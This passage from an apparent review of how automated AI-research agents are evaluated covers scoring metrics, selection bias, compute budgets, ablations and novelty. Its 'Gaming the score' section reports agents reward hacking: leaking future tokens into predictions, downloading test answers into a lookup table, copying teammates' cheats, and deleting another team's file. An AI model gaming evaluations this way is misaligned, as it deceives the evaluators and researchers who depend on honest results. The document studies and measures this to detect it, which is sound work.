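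Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on 99 submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers, though the sample included only four of these papers, and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's. For each of the other agents it certified between 8% and 17%, including 14% for Claude-Opus-5.5, even though the judge had passed 90% of that agent's integrity items. This may be because the rubrics contain only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers. An agent that reports its headline results correctly can pass those items even if many of its other numbers have no clear source.

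A reported number can match the log and still come from a faulty experiment, and detecting the fault may require rerunning the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that reads the paper, inspects the code and repeats the experiments. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In one project, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, calculated from only some of the examples, while the evaluator's reruns gave 0.72.

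The evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code, or let it read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The full version found 67 of the 87 problems the experts identified and 51 they had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project, which limits the comparison. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem. Human researchers produced ten of the 30 projects, and the code for those also failed to run in places.

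## Effectiveness, the improvement a produced method brings

A paper can report its results accurately and still present a method that is worse than what researchers already had. Evaluators state effectiveness in several ways:

- The raw score is the result in the task's own units, such as 70% accuracy.
- The gain is the difference between the raw score and the baseline's score.
- The normalised gain is the system's gain divided by the best gain that people have achieved over the same baseline.
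- The win rate is the share of runs in which the method beats the baseline.

Averaging raw scores across tasks, as the NanoResearch benchmark does, mostly measures how hard the tasks are. The average raw score equals the average baseline score plus the average gain, and baselines can differ by tens of points between tasks, while gains are often only a few points. If one system finishes tasks with a baseline of 90% and improves each by 1 point, and another finishes tasks with a baseline of 40% and improves each by 10, their averages are 91% and 50%, although the second system's gain is ten times larger. If both systems finish the same tasks, their baselines are the same and the raw averages rank them correctly, but the averages still don't show whether either system beat the existing methods.

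Averaging raw results makes even less sense when tasks use different metrics. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on problems from Nature-family papers, therefore converts each result into a relative gain over the published result. A score of +0.177 means the agent's result is 17.7% better.

A gain also depends on the baseline, since a method can beat a weak baseline and still lose to a strong one. *MLS-Bench* (2026) provides at least three strong human baselines for each of its 140 tasks and tests each method in at least three settings.

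The win rate avoids the problem of units, but it counts a gain of 0.1 points as much as a gain of 10. If results vary from run to run, a system that resubmitted the baseline unchanged could also win about half its comparisons by chance. Average gains are sensitive to this noise too when systems perform similarly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares seven agents on 18 machine-learning tasks with three runs each, and the margins between the leading agents are small relative to the variation between runs.

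### Running hundreds of ideas automatically

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) measures how much language models' ideas improve on a baseline once software has carried them out. The study focuses on ideas and experiments and leaves out paper writing.

The evaluation has two tasks, each with working code, fixed data and a baseline. The post-training task is to find a better way of training a small model to solve maths problems. The supplied code reaches 48.0% accuracy using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The pre-training task is to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss (its error in predicting unseen text) of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The supplied code takes 35.9 minutes.

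Si and colleagues gave each pre-training idea the same 25 minutes of training and compared the final losses. The baseline's loss was 3.255. They measured the time to reach a loss of 3.28 only for the best solution.

Each idea passes through three components:

1. The implementer gives the idea and the baseline code to a language model, which drafts ten code changes in parallel. If a change doesn't fit the existing code, the model sees the error log and can revise the change up to twice. The implementer keeps the first change that fits.
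2. The scheduler works out what hardware the experiment needs and submits the job when that hardware is free.
3. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the program crashes, the worker stops and the idea counts as failed.

Si and colleagues first drew 50 ideas from each model and reported the completion rate (the share of ideas that produced a valid result), the average result over the completed ideas, and the best result.

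The completion rate depended heavily on which model wrote the code. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet coded its own ideas, 84% ran successfully on post-training and 90% on pre-training. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, the rates fell to 42% and 78%, so the post-training average covered 21 ideas instead of 42. Most failures came from ideas that needed complicated changes or extra software packages. An average over completed ideas is therefore biased towards simple ones, and the bias can grow when the coding model fails more often.

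The researchers then used an evolutionary search to let the models learn from the results. The first round contained only new ideas. In each later round, the model produced some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and others by looking at a random sample of earlier ideas and proposing something different. The split started even and shifted towards combinations. The search ran for ten rounds, each with 50 ideas for post-training and 80 for pre-training. It found better ideas than sampling the same number independently and keeping the best.

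On post-training, Claude-4.5-Sonnet reached 69.4% in an early round by replacing GRPO's objective with a simpler one and tuning the settings. On pre-training, Claude-4.5-Opus reduced the loss to 3.141 through architectural changes, tuning and averaging saved copies of the model. That solution reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes.

Most ideas were much less successful. Si and colleagues separated changes to existing settings from algorithmic ideas, which need new code. In pre-training, the algorithmic ideas averaged losses between 3.42 and 3.89, depending on the model, which is worse than the baseline. In post-training, the averages for both kinds of idea ranged from 44.4% to 48.4%, compared with the baseline's 48.0%. A laboratory that can test hundreds of ideas benefits from the best result, but one that can test only a single idea should expect, if the experiment runs, a result closer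 to the average.

### Computing the normalised gain

Normalised gain puts the two tasks on the same scale:

normalised gain = (s − b) / (h − b)

Here s is the system's score, b is the baseline's score and h is the best human score. A value of 0 means no improvement over the baseline, 1 means the system matched the best human gain, and a negative value means the method is worse than the baseline. If lower scores are better, as with training time, both differences change sign, so the formula still works.

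| Task | Baseline | Search | Best human | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 1.03 |
| Pre-training (time) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min | 0.48 |

The system gained 21.4 points on post-training, compared with 20.8 for the best human solution. On pre-training, it saved 16.2 minutes, compared with 33.8 for the best human solution.

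The human post-training score is the best result on the leaderboard of a Stanford graduate class that had the task as an assignment, so the 1.03 means the system did slightly better than the best student in one class. The human pre-training score was the record, as of December 2025, in a public contest to train this model as fast as possible, so the 0.48 is a comparison with a specialist record. Both comparisons use models and human results from late 2025.

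The time people had can also affect the comparison. In RE-Bench, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, 61 experts attempted seven research-engineering problems for eight hours at a time. The benchmark's figure for 32 hours of human work is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and one person working for 32 hours might get a different result. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) lists the source of every human score it uses for normalisation, so that readers can check such choices. On one of its tasks, cancer detection, the best human score is already the maximum of 1.000, so no system could have a normalised gain above 1 there.

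The normalised gain also depends on the scale. The search made pre-training 1.8 times as fast, while the human record was 17 times as fast as the baseline. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the time counts equally, the system achieved 21% of the human improvement, compared with 48% on a linear scale. Further human progress would barely change the linear score, because the human record has already cut most of the baseline's 35.9 minutes. Even a record of zero minutes would only lower the system's normalised gain from 0.48 to 0.45.

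### Training a model to propose better ideas

Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-30B, the open-weight model that proposes the ideas. Each idea's reward was its measured result, or zero if the idea failed. For pre-training, the reward was 1 divided by the loss.

The average reward on post-training rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, and on pre-training from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best result in each round fluctuated without improving. On pre-training, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes, altering a normalisation layer and averaging saved copies of the model. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The model also wrote less and less reasoning before proposing an idea. Ideas with long reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

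Failed ideas earn zero, so the average reward equals the completion rate multiplied by the average reward of the completed ideas. It can therefore rise without any idea getting better. If every completed post-training idea matched the baseline's accuracy of 0.48, an increase in completion from 53% to 71% would produce the whole rise from 0.253 to 0.343. Under the same assumption, an increase in completion from 63% to 80% would produce the whole rise on pre-training. Si and colleagues report that average pre-training loss fell from 5.150 to 4.066, but they get those numbers by inverting an average reward that includes the zeros for failed ideas, so part of the apparent fall may come from fewer failures.

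### What to do with failed runs

An invented example shows how much the treatment of failed runs can matter. System A completes 18 of 20 runs with an average accuracy of 70, System B completes 10 of 20 with an average of 76, and the baseline scores 68 on every task.

| Treatment of failed runs | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Give them the baseline score | 69.8 | 72.0 |
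| Give them zero | 63.0 | 38.0 |

B leads under the first two rules and A under the third. If f is the score for a failed run, A's average is 63 + 0.1f and B's is 38 + 0.5f, so A leads only when f is below 62.5.

Leaving out failures makes sense for someone who can rerun the system until it succeeds and wants to know how good the resulting method will be. To check that B didn't just finish the easier tasks, an evaluator can compare the systems only on tasks that both completed.

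Giving failed runs the baseline score suits someone who already has a working method and will keep it if the run fails. The average gain is then the completion rate multiplied by the average gain of the completed runs, which is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points for A and 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 for B. This rule does not count the time and computing power wasted on failed runs.

Scoring a failed run as zero makes sense if the failure leaves the user with nothing. But zero is 68 points below the baseline, while a successful run gains only 2 or 8, so the average mostly measures completion. And if the metric measures error, zero would be a perfect score. Reporting the completion rate and the gain of completed runs separately avoids these problems, because readers can then apply whichever rule fits their situation.

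### One win in 15 runs

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether agents can improve on a strong baseline they can see and run. They took five papers that had won distinctions at leading 2025 conferences and removed each paper's method from its code. The agent received the data, the evaluation program and the earlier methods the paper had used for comparison, and had to invent a better method. The five resulting tasks have 39 subtasks, mostly different datasets or settings, and each task has one primary subtask.

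The main agent used GPT-5, with $10 for calls to the model and 12 hours on a single GPU per run. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked pages about the original papers. In 15 runs, three on each task, it beat the strongest supplied baseline on the primary subtask once and completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 1% to 30%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the runs cover only five tasks.

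Garikaparthi and colleagues continued the best run on each task with another $10 and 12 hours, but most of these runs made no further progress. They also gave the agent a short description of the withheld method's main idea. On the task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline. This suggests that the agent often found it harder to carry out an idea than to find one.

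To compare tasks, the benchmark divides the agent's score by the score of the withheld method. Unlike normalised gain, this ratio doesn't subtract the baseline. The table shows both measures, using the agent's best scores from three runs. The two time-series rows use variants of the same metric.

| Task and metric | Baseline | Agent | Withheld method | Ratio | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
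| Learning new categories, accuracy | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 | 0.91 | −5.0 |
| Matching images to text, recall | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 | 0.93 | −0.6 |
| Explaining time series, variant A | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 | 1.27 | 9.4 |
| Explaining time series, variant Z | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.602 | 0.87 | −1.7 |

The agent could have scored a ratio of 0.99 by submitting the supplied baseline unchanged, so its 0.91 is a worse result than the existing method's, even though it looks close to the best human result.

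Normalised gain makes that failure visible but exaggerates results when the human gain is small. The withheld method for learning new categories improved on the baseline by only 1.26 points, so the agent's loss of 6.33 points becomes −5.0. The time-series win becomes 9.4 because the human gain was just 0.015. The agent fell below the baseline in three of the four rows, yet the four values average about 0.5, which would suggest that it typically achieved half the human gain. When the human gain is this small, it is better to report the tasks individually or use the median, which here is −1.1.

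The agent won only on the time-series task. It beat both the baseline and the withheld method on variant A but lost to both on variant Z. The benchmark averages the two variants, and the agent's average of 0.56 was above the baseline's 0.51.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, under limits of $20 and 24 hours. Claude Code's average ratio was 0.240 and Codex's was 0.621. Most of this difference comes from completion, as in the invented example. Claude Code produced no valid result on three of the five primary subtasks, and the average counts these as zero. Over the two subtasks it completed, its average is 0.601.

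These results come from 2025 agents, and the win rate depends strongly on the problems and the comparison. In *Scientist World*, for example, agents usually beat the published method when they had its code.

### Twenty tasks without starting code

ResearchGym gives agents a baseline to fall back on, but *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) provides no baseline code. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers and include predicting the properties of molecules, forecasting time series and answering questions. An agent receives a description, data and the scoring program, but is not told about the best published method or its score. It has 24 hours on one H200 GPU and can use pretrained models from the internet. Lupidi and colleagues ran 14 agents at least ten times each on every task. The agents combined six language models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, with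 different search procedures.

Without a supplied baseline, the benchmark needs another zero point. It uses the worst valid score that any agent obtained on the task, while 1 corresponds to the best published result:

normalised score = (φ(s) − φ(w)) / (φ(p) − φ(w)), where φ(x) = −log₁₀|x − o|

Here, s is the agent's score, w the worst score, p the published score, and o the best possible score, such as 100% accuracy. The logarithm gives equal credit for each tenfold reduction in error, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%.

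For example, suppose an agent reaches 80% accuracy, the worst agent 50% and the published method 90%. The errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the first agent's normalised score is 0.57. If another agent submits a solution with 20% accuracy, the zero point drops and the first agent's score rises to 0.67, although its method hasn't changed. A positive score also doesn't show an improvement on existing methods, since an agent can beat the worst submission and still do worse than a simple existing method.

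A failed run scores zero, the same as the worst valid submission. This is a milder penalty than zero accuracy, but completion still matters. The agent with the highest average score, 0.402, used gpt-oss-120b and a tree search that always continued from the best solution so far. It submitted valid solutions in 80% of runs, while the agent that did so most often, in 91% of runs, averaged 0.302.

On four of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the published result. On one of them, classifying how two sentences relate, the agent combined two language models and reached 93.1%, while the published method used one model and reached 90.5%. On another, forecasting ride-share data, the published method was a general-purpose model that had not been trained on that dataset, while the agent trained one specifically for it. Beating a published number is therefore weaker evidence of a better method than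 beating a baseline under the same conditions.

Task difficulty has a large effect on scores even after normalisation. Agents using the tree search averaged 0.67 on the five easiest tasks and 0.03 on the five hardest. This 0.64 gap is wider than the 0.38 gap between the best and worst of the 14 agents overall. Lupidi and colleagues grouped the tasks by the agents' own scores, which guarantees some gap, though not one this large.

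Newer agents score much higher. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) reported in August that the same tree-search software reached 0.684 with the newer model Qwen3.6-27B and a more reliable way of scoring solutions during the search. The time limit and hardware were unchanged, but the comparison with 0.402 is exact only if both studies used the same worst scores.

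Foster and colleagues then had the agent draft 15 candidate solutions at each step, while a language model compared them in pairs and chose one to run. This raised the average to 0.711, or 0.729 if the model could first run small pilot experiments. Running all 15 candidates and choosing the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, without counting the extra computing time. Letting the model choose thus gave most of the benefit of testing every candidate, while using much less computing time.

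An agent can also beat more of the published results when it has far more computing power. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave their agent eight H200 GPUs for about 72 hours per run, 24 times the original GPU budget. It beat the published result on 11 of the 20 tasks. They inspected the code by hand and found that only six of the 11 wins had no integrity problems. Four of these were in predicting molecular properties, where the agent trained its models from scratch and reduced the error by 8% to 29%. But on a set of financial questions, it scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published 0.78, because it had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table.

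## What can make an improvement look larger than it is

Evaluators can overstate a gain even when there is no cheating like AIRA2's, for example by reporting the luckiest of many results, giving one system more time than another, or comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline.

### Picking the best of many results

Suppose a system tests 50 ideas that have no effect, and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 50 will still seem to beat the baseline by about 2.25 points on average. This expected lead is the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of ideas. The factor is 1.03 for four ideas, 1.77 for 16, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. Because it grows so slowly, halving the noise usually reduces the false lead more than testing fewer ideas does.

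Real ideas differ in quality, so the best score usually reflects both merit and luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the average size of the lucky part. If the ideas' true effects have a standard deviation of s and the noise is independent, it is

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

If s and e are both one point, the highest-scoring of 50 ideas will appear 3.18 points better than average, and half of that lead will be real. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, finds that it is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly equal. Under those conditions, some statistical corrections make the winner look worse than it is.

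An evaluator can correct this bias by running a held-out test of both the winner and the baseline, provided they report the new result whatever it is. Rerunning ten finalists and reporting the best of them reintroduces the bias.

Hu and Tang measured how much reusing test items inflates scores when language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. When the program reused the same 16 items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points,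 so the final test needs many items as well as fresh ones.

Si and colleagues' search reached 69.4% on post-training with the best of 500 ideas, and the same arithmetic gives a rough check on that score. For luck alone to produce the 21.4-point gain over the baseline, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 7 points, so most of the gain is probably real. The 0.6-point lead over the best student is much weaker evidence, especially since the student's score was also the best of many.

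The formula can overestimate the bias if e is the usual margin of error for a single test score. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own program, Orcetra, which automatically chooses and tunes models for tables of data. It had tested dozens of candidates on the test set and reported the best score. The standard approximation predicted an average inflation of 1.30 accuracy points, but the measured bias never exceeded 0.27. All the candidates were tested on the same examples, so an unusually easy set raised all their scores together and gave none an advantage. Even this small bias mattered, because Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two competitors was only 0.10 points.

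### Several attempts at the same task

Allowing several attempts at each task also raises a system's score, as when o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, calculated such rates with the formula

pass@k = average over competitions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the agent made at a competition, c is the number that earned a medal, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random include no medal. For example, if an agent earned medals in two of 16 attempts, its chance of earning at least one medal in eight attempts is 1 − 3003/12870, or 77%.

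o1-preview's 34.1% is far below the 77% that equal chances on every competition would give, so its successes were concentrated in certain competitions. Both of its rates would fit an agent with a roughly even chance on a third of the competitions and no chance on the rest.

Unequal numbers of attempts can hide a large difference between models. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of single attempts, about half of o1-preview's rate. With six attempts it reached 17.0%, so its best of six would have tied with o1-preview's single attempts.

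The eight-attempt rate also depends on knowing which attempt succeeded. MLE-bench's hidden grader identifies it, but a user without the answers has to choose one of the eight submissions, and choosing at random would bring the rate back to 16.9%. For a realistic best-of-N score, evaluators should have the system pick its submission before the hidden test, and they should report N.

These are 2024 results, and later systems have done better. *The FM Agent* (2025), for example, reports a system that beat o1-preview on every measure the benchmark defines.

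### Unequal budgets

Rankings can also change with the time allowed, as they did between agents and human experts in RE-Bench's 2024 results. A claim that either side won therefore has to state the time limit.

Extra time or hardware helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 8.7% with 24 hours per competition to 11.8% with 100 hours. A second GPU made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they read. Two of the three agent programs they tested often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to keep improving for the full 24 hours.

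A stated budget may also differ from the actual one. Orcetra had a limit of 60 seconds per dataset, but it checked the time only before starting a new candidate and let each candidate finish. It used a median of 120 seconds, while its competitors AutoGluon and FLAML used 62 and 70.

Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 datasets with an external time limit, equal shares of the processor and no selection on the test set. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each competitor was small enough to be due to chance. On the 104 datasets where they could isolate the selection rule, it accounted for 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time.

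### Counting gains per hour of experiments

An evaluator can also make the budget part of the score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much experimental computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. It has eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each run has a budget of 40 hours of active computing on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time.

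The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment, and a separate agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. It receives validation scores, but the final score comes from a hidden test set.

The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, for human researchers as well as models, so that the score reflects how well they choose experiments and learn from the results. Otherwise, a model that writes code with fewer bugs could score higher even if its experiments were no better chosen. The score still depends on the Coder, because an idea that Opus 4.8 can't implement gets no credit.

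Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two working on each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours, at the same score

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model take to reach the lower of their two final scores. The run that ended lower counts as having used its whole budget, and the other counts only the time it took to first reach that score. If the expert finishes lower with a budget of 40 hours and the model first reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

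Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to matching the expert's final result after about 17 of the 40 hours. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. Selection favors the expert baseline here, because it is the best human attempt, while the model's figure averages six runs per task.

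Progress late in a run is often slow, so a slightly better score can correspond to many hours saved. A compute multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that the resulting method is 2.3 times as good. Slow late progress may also help explain why the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the expert's has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

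Newer models also make better use of long compute budgets. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution's test score after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

TasteVal's tasks are easier to measure than many research problems because the Researcher can get a quick, reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts Claude was compared with still had the scores.

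### Tuning, new methods and weak baselines

A gain can be real but have a different cause from the one the paper claims. Most machine-learning methods have hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that someone chooses before training. A system that invents a method will usually tune these settings too, and the tuning may account for most of the gain. To separate the two, an evaluator needs four results, as in this invented example:

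| | Original settings | Tuned settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 70 | 74 |
| New method | 71 | 76 |

The tuned new method scores 6 points higher than the untuned baseline. But tuning the baseline alone would have gained 4 points, so the new method adds only 2. The baseline therefore needs as much tuning as the new method, including the same number of trials and computing time.

In an earlier test, Orcetra's search beat the best of its standard models on 87.8% of datasets, but the comparison was unfair because the search had tried a median of 48 candidates, while the standard pool had at most 12. Even if all the candidates were equally good, the best of 48 would be expected to beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise.

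A baseline can also get worse between two tests. When Zhang and Zhao reran the 131 regression datasets to test a new feature, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91. But Orcetra's score was identical on 117 of them, and the new feature never produced the winning model. The computer was busier during the second test, so the baselines, AutoGluon and FLAML, tried fewer models because they kept closer to their time limits, while Orcetra ran for longer. For a fair comparison, every method has to run again under the same conditions.

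An ablation can show which part of a method causes the gain. Suppose the new method in the table uses a new training objective and also averages saved copies of the model. If its score drops from 76 to 75.8 without the objective and to 74 without the averaging, the averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain, even if the paper is about the objective.

An ablation can make a component look more important than it is if the evaluator doesn't retune the method after removing that component, because settings chosen for the full version may suit the reduced one badly. If two components do the same job, removing either one may barely lower performance, even though removing both would lower it a lot. Each version also needs several runs. In their first experiment, the strongest human experts in TasteVal measured how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored any single-run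 improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

The best post-training result in Si and colleagues' study, 69.4%, counts as tuning under their definition because the existing settings were enough to produce it. The same model's best algorithmic idea reached 67.4%. For the other two models, tuning peaked at about 50%, while algorithmic ideas reached 60.0% and 61.6%. Each label covers a whole idea, even when several changes contributed to its gain. One idea for adjusting the difficulty of the training problems scored 64.0%, but it also reused "the proven hyper-parameters" from earlier attempts, so only an ablation could show how much the difficulty adjustment added.

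Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the final solutions in their benchmark into four classes. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a new component. Most solutions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, most from better runs were composed, and none were invented. The human experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so they also made their gains on these tasks without inventing a component.

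### Gaming the score

An agent games a score, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the evaluation without doing the intended task. It may find the answers, train on data reserved for testing, or change how the evaluation program works. While Si and colleagues were developing their pre-training task, models several times changed the architecture of the network being trained so that information about future words leaked into its predictions. This lowers the measured error without making the network better at predicting text.

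The researchers responded with an evaluation that predicts one token at a time, so the model cannot use later text. For post-training, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the coding system could not open or change. Zhang and colleagues' MLRC-Bench, a set of seven research competitions, combines protected code with a hidden test. The agent selects its final version using development data, and that version is then scored on the hidden test.

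Neither measure helps if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. AIRA2's downloaded answers are an example. Evaluators can detect such cases by reading the agent's logs and comparing its code with published solutions. MLE-bench disqualifies a submission if its code is more than 60% similar to any of 50 leading public solutions for the competition.

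Detection also misses some cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating rates as lower limits because its automated monitor may overlook some attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for those planted loopholes.

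The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
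| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models are uncertain. The rates may also differ in research tasks. Gray Swan's definition includes harmful shortcuts that have little to do with inflating a research result, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file another team was using.

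The design of the task also matters. In TasteVal, where the Researcher cannot run code or see the test set, an audit found no cheating in the final solutions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5. The auditor was also based on Opus 5.5, and people checked only the cases it flagged, so the audit may have missed some cheating.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when a system keeps the best of many attempts, because a cheated score is often the highest. If each attempt independently had a 4.1% chance of cheating, 50 attempts would include at least one cheat 88% of the time. At 0.8%, the figure would be 33%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore inspect the winning attempt first.

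Cheating can also spread between agents that share their results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated before seeing any other agent's work, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat did so. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A research system that builds on its own earlier attempts may therefore need to delete cheated solutions from its archive, since marking them as failures might not stop later agents from copying them.

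## Novelty as a relation between a work and earlier literature

A method can improve on its baseline without being new, because someone else may have published it first. A work is novel to the extent that its contributions are absent from a stated body of earlier literature, called the reference pool. Liu and Zhai (2026) say in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* that papers are novel only relative to some body of prior work. The pool also needs a cut-off date, since an idea that was new in 2017 may be standard by 2026.

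Whether a paper is new depends on which earlier papers it is compared with. Suppose a system proposes to select training data with a formula that a statistician published in 1998 for choosing survey respondents. The idea may be new to the last five years of machine-learning papers, but it is not new to science as a whole. Evaluators usually have to use a small set of earlier papers. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) compares each generated law with only the 66 to 71 papers that a search tool found on its topic, because comparing it with the field's full literature is not yet feasible.

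When the pool of earlier papers is small, "old" is a safer verdict than "new", because a single paper can show that an idea is old, while "new" only means that the search found no match. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, describes the same asymmetry. The literature it retrieved supported claims that a paper was novel more strongly than claims that it wasn't, whether the reviewer was human or AI.

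### Quality, surprise, diversity and novelty to the system

Novelty is separate from quality, since even a badly run experiment can test a new idea. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, scores novelty separately from validity and impact. Novelty also differs from surprise, which depends on what the reader expected. A new measurement can confirm what everyone expected, and an old result can surprise someone who missed the original paper. Diversity is different again because it describes a set of ideas, and a hundred ideas can all be absent from the literature but nearly identical to one another.

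An idea can also be new to the system that produced it but not to the world. The philosopher Margaret Boden draws this distinction in *Computer models of creativity*. A psychologically creative idea is new to the person who has it, while a historically creative idea is one that no one has had before. Boden also requires a creative idea to be valuable, so her concept of creativity is narrower than novelty.

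*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of novelty for agents working on ten MLE-bench competitions. Psychological novelty, measured by comparing each solution with the agent's earlier ones in the same run, declined as the runs went on. For historical novelty, the paper compared solutions with 877 to 3,747 public notebooks per competition, and the agents' solutions scored higher than those of human medal winners. But a technique from a well-known paper would also count as historically new if none of the notebooks had used it.

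### Four hard cases

**An unwitting rediscovery** is not novel if the pool of earlier literature contains the original. It may still show ability, and Boden notes in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) that people are not necessarily less creative because someone else had their idea first. It is often unclear whether a language model rediscovered an idea or reproduced it from its training data, but the idea is not novel in either case.

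**A known method applied to a new problem** is new in one respect. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) counts known elements in a new combination or context as novel. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) is more exact and counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. This rule is generous, because a new way of testing an old method is enough. An evaluator should therefore state which part is new.

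A paraphrased copy of an earlier paper contains new sentences but no new contribution, so it is not novel. This makes it a useful test for any automatic novelty metric that works on text.

A paper with one old and two new contributions is partly novel. A yes-or-no verdict can't show this, but a score equal to the fraction of contributions that are new would be 2/3.

### Computing novelty from text

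Most automatic metrics start with an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, trained an embedding on 23 million papers and represented each paper by the average vector of the words in its title and abstract. They measured the distance between two papers a and b as

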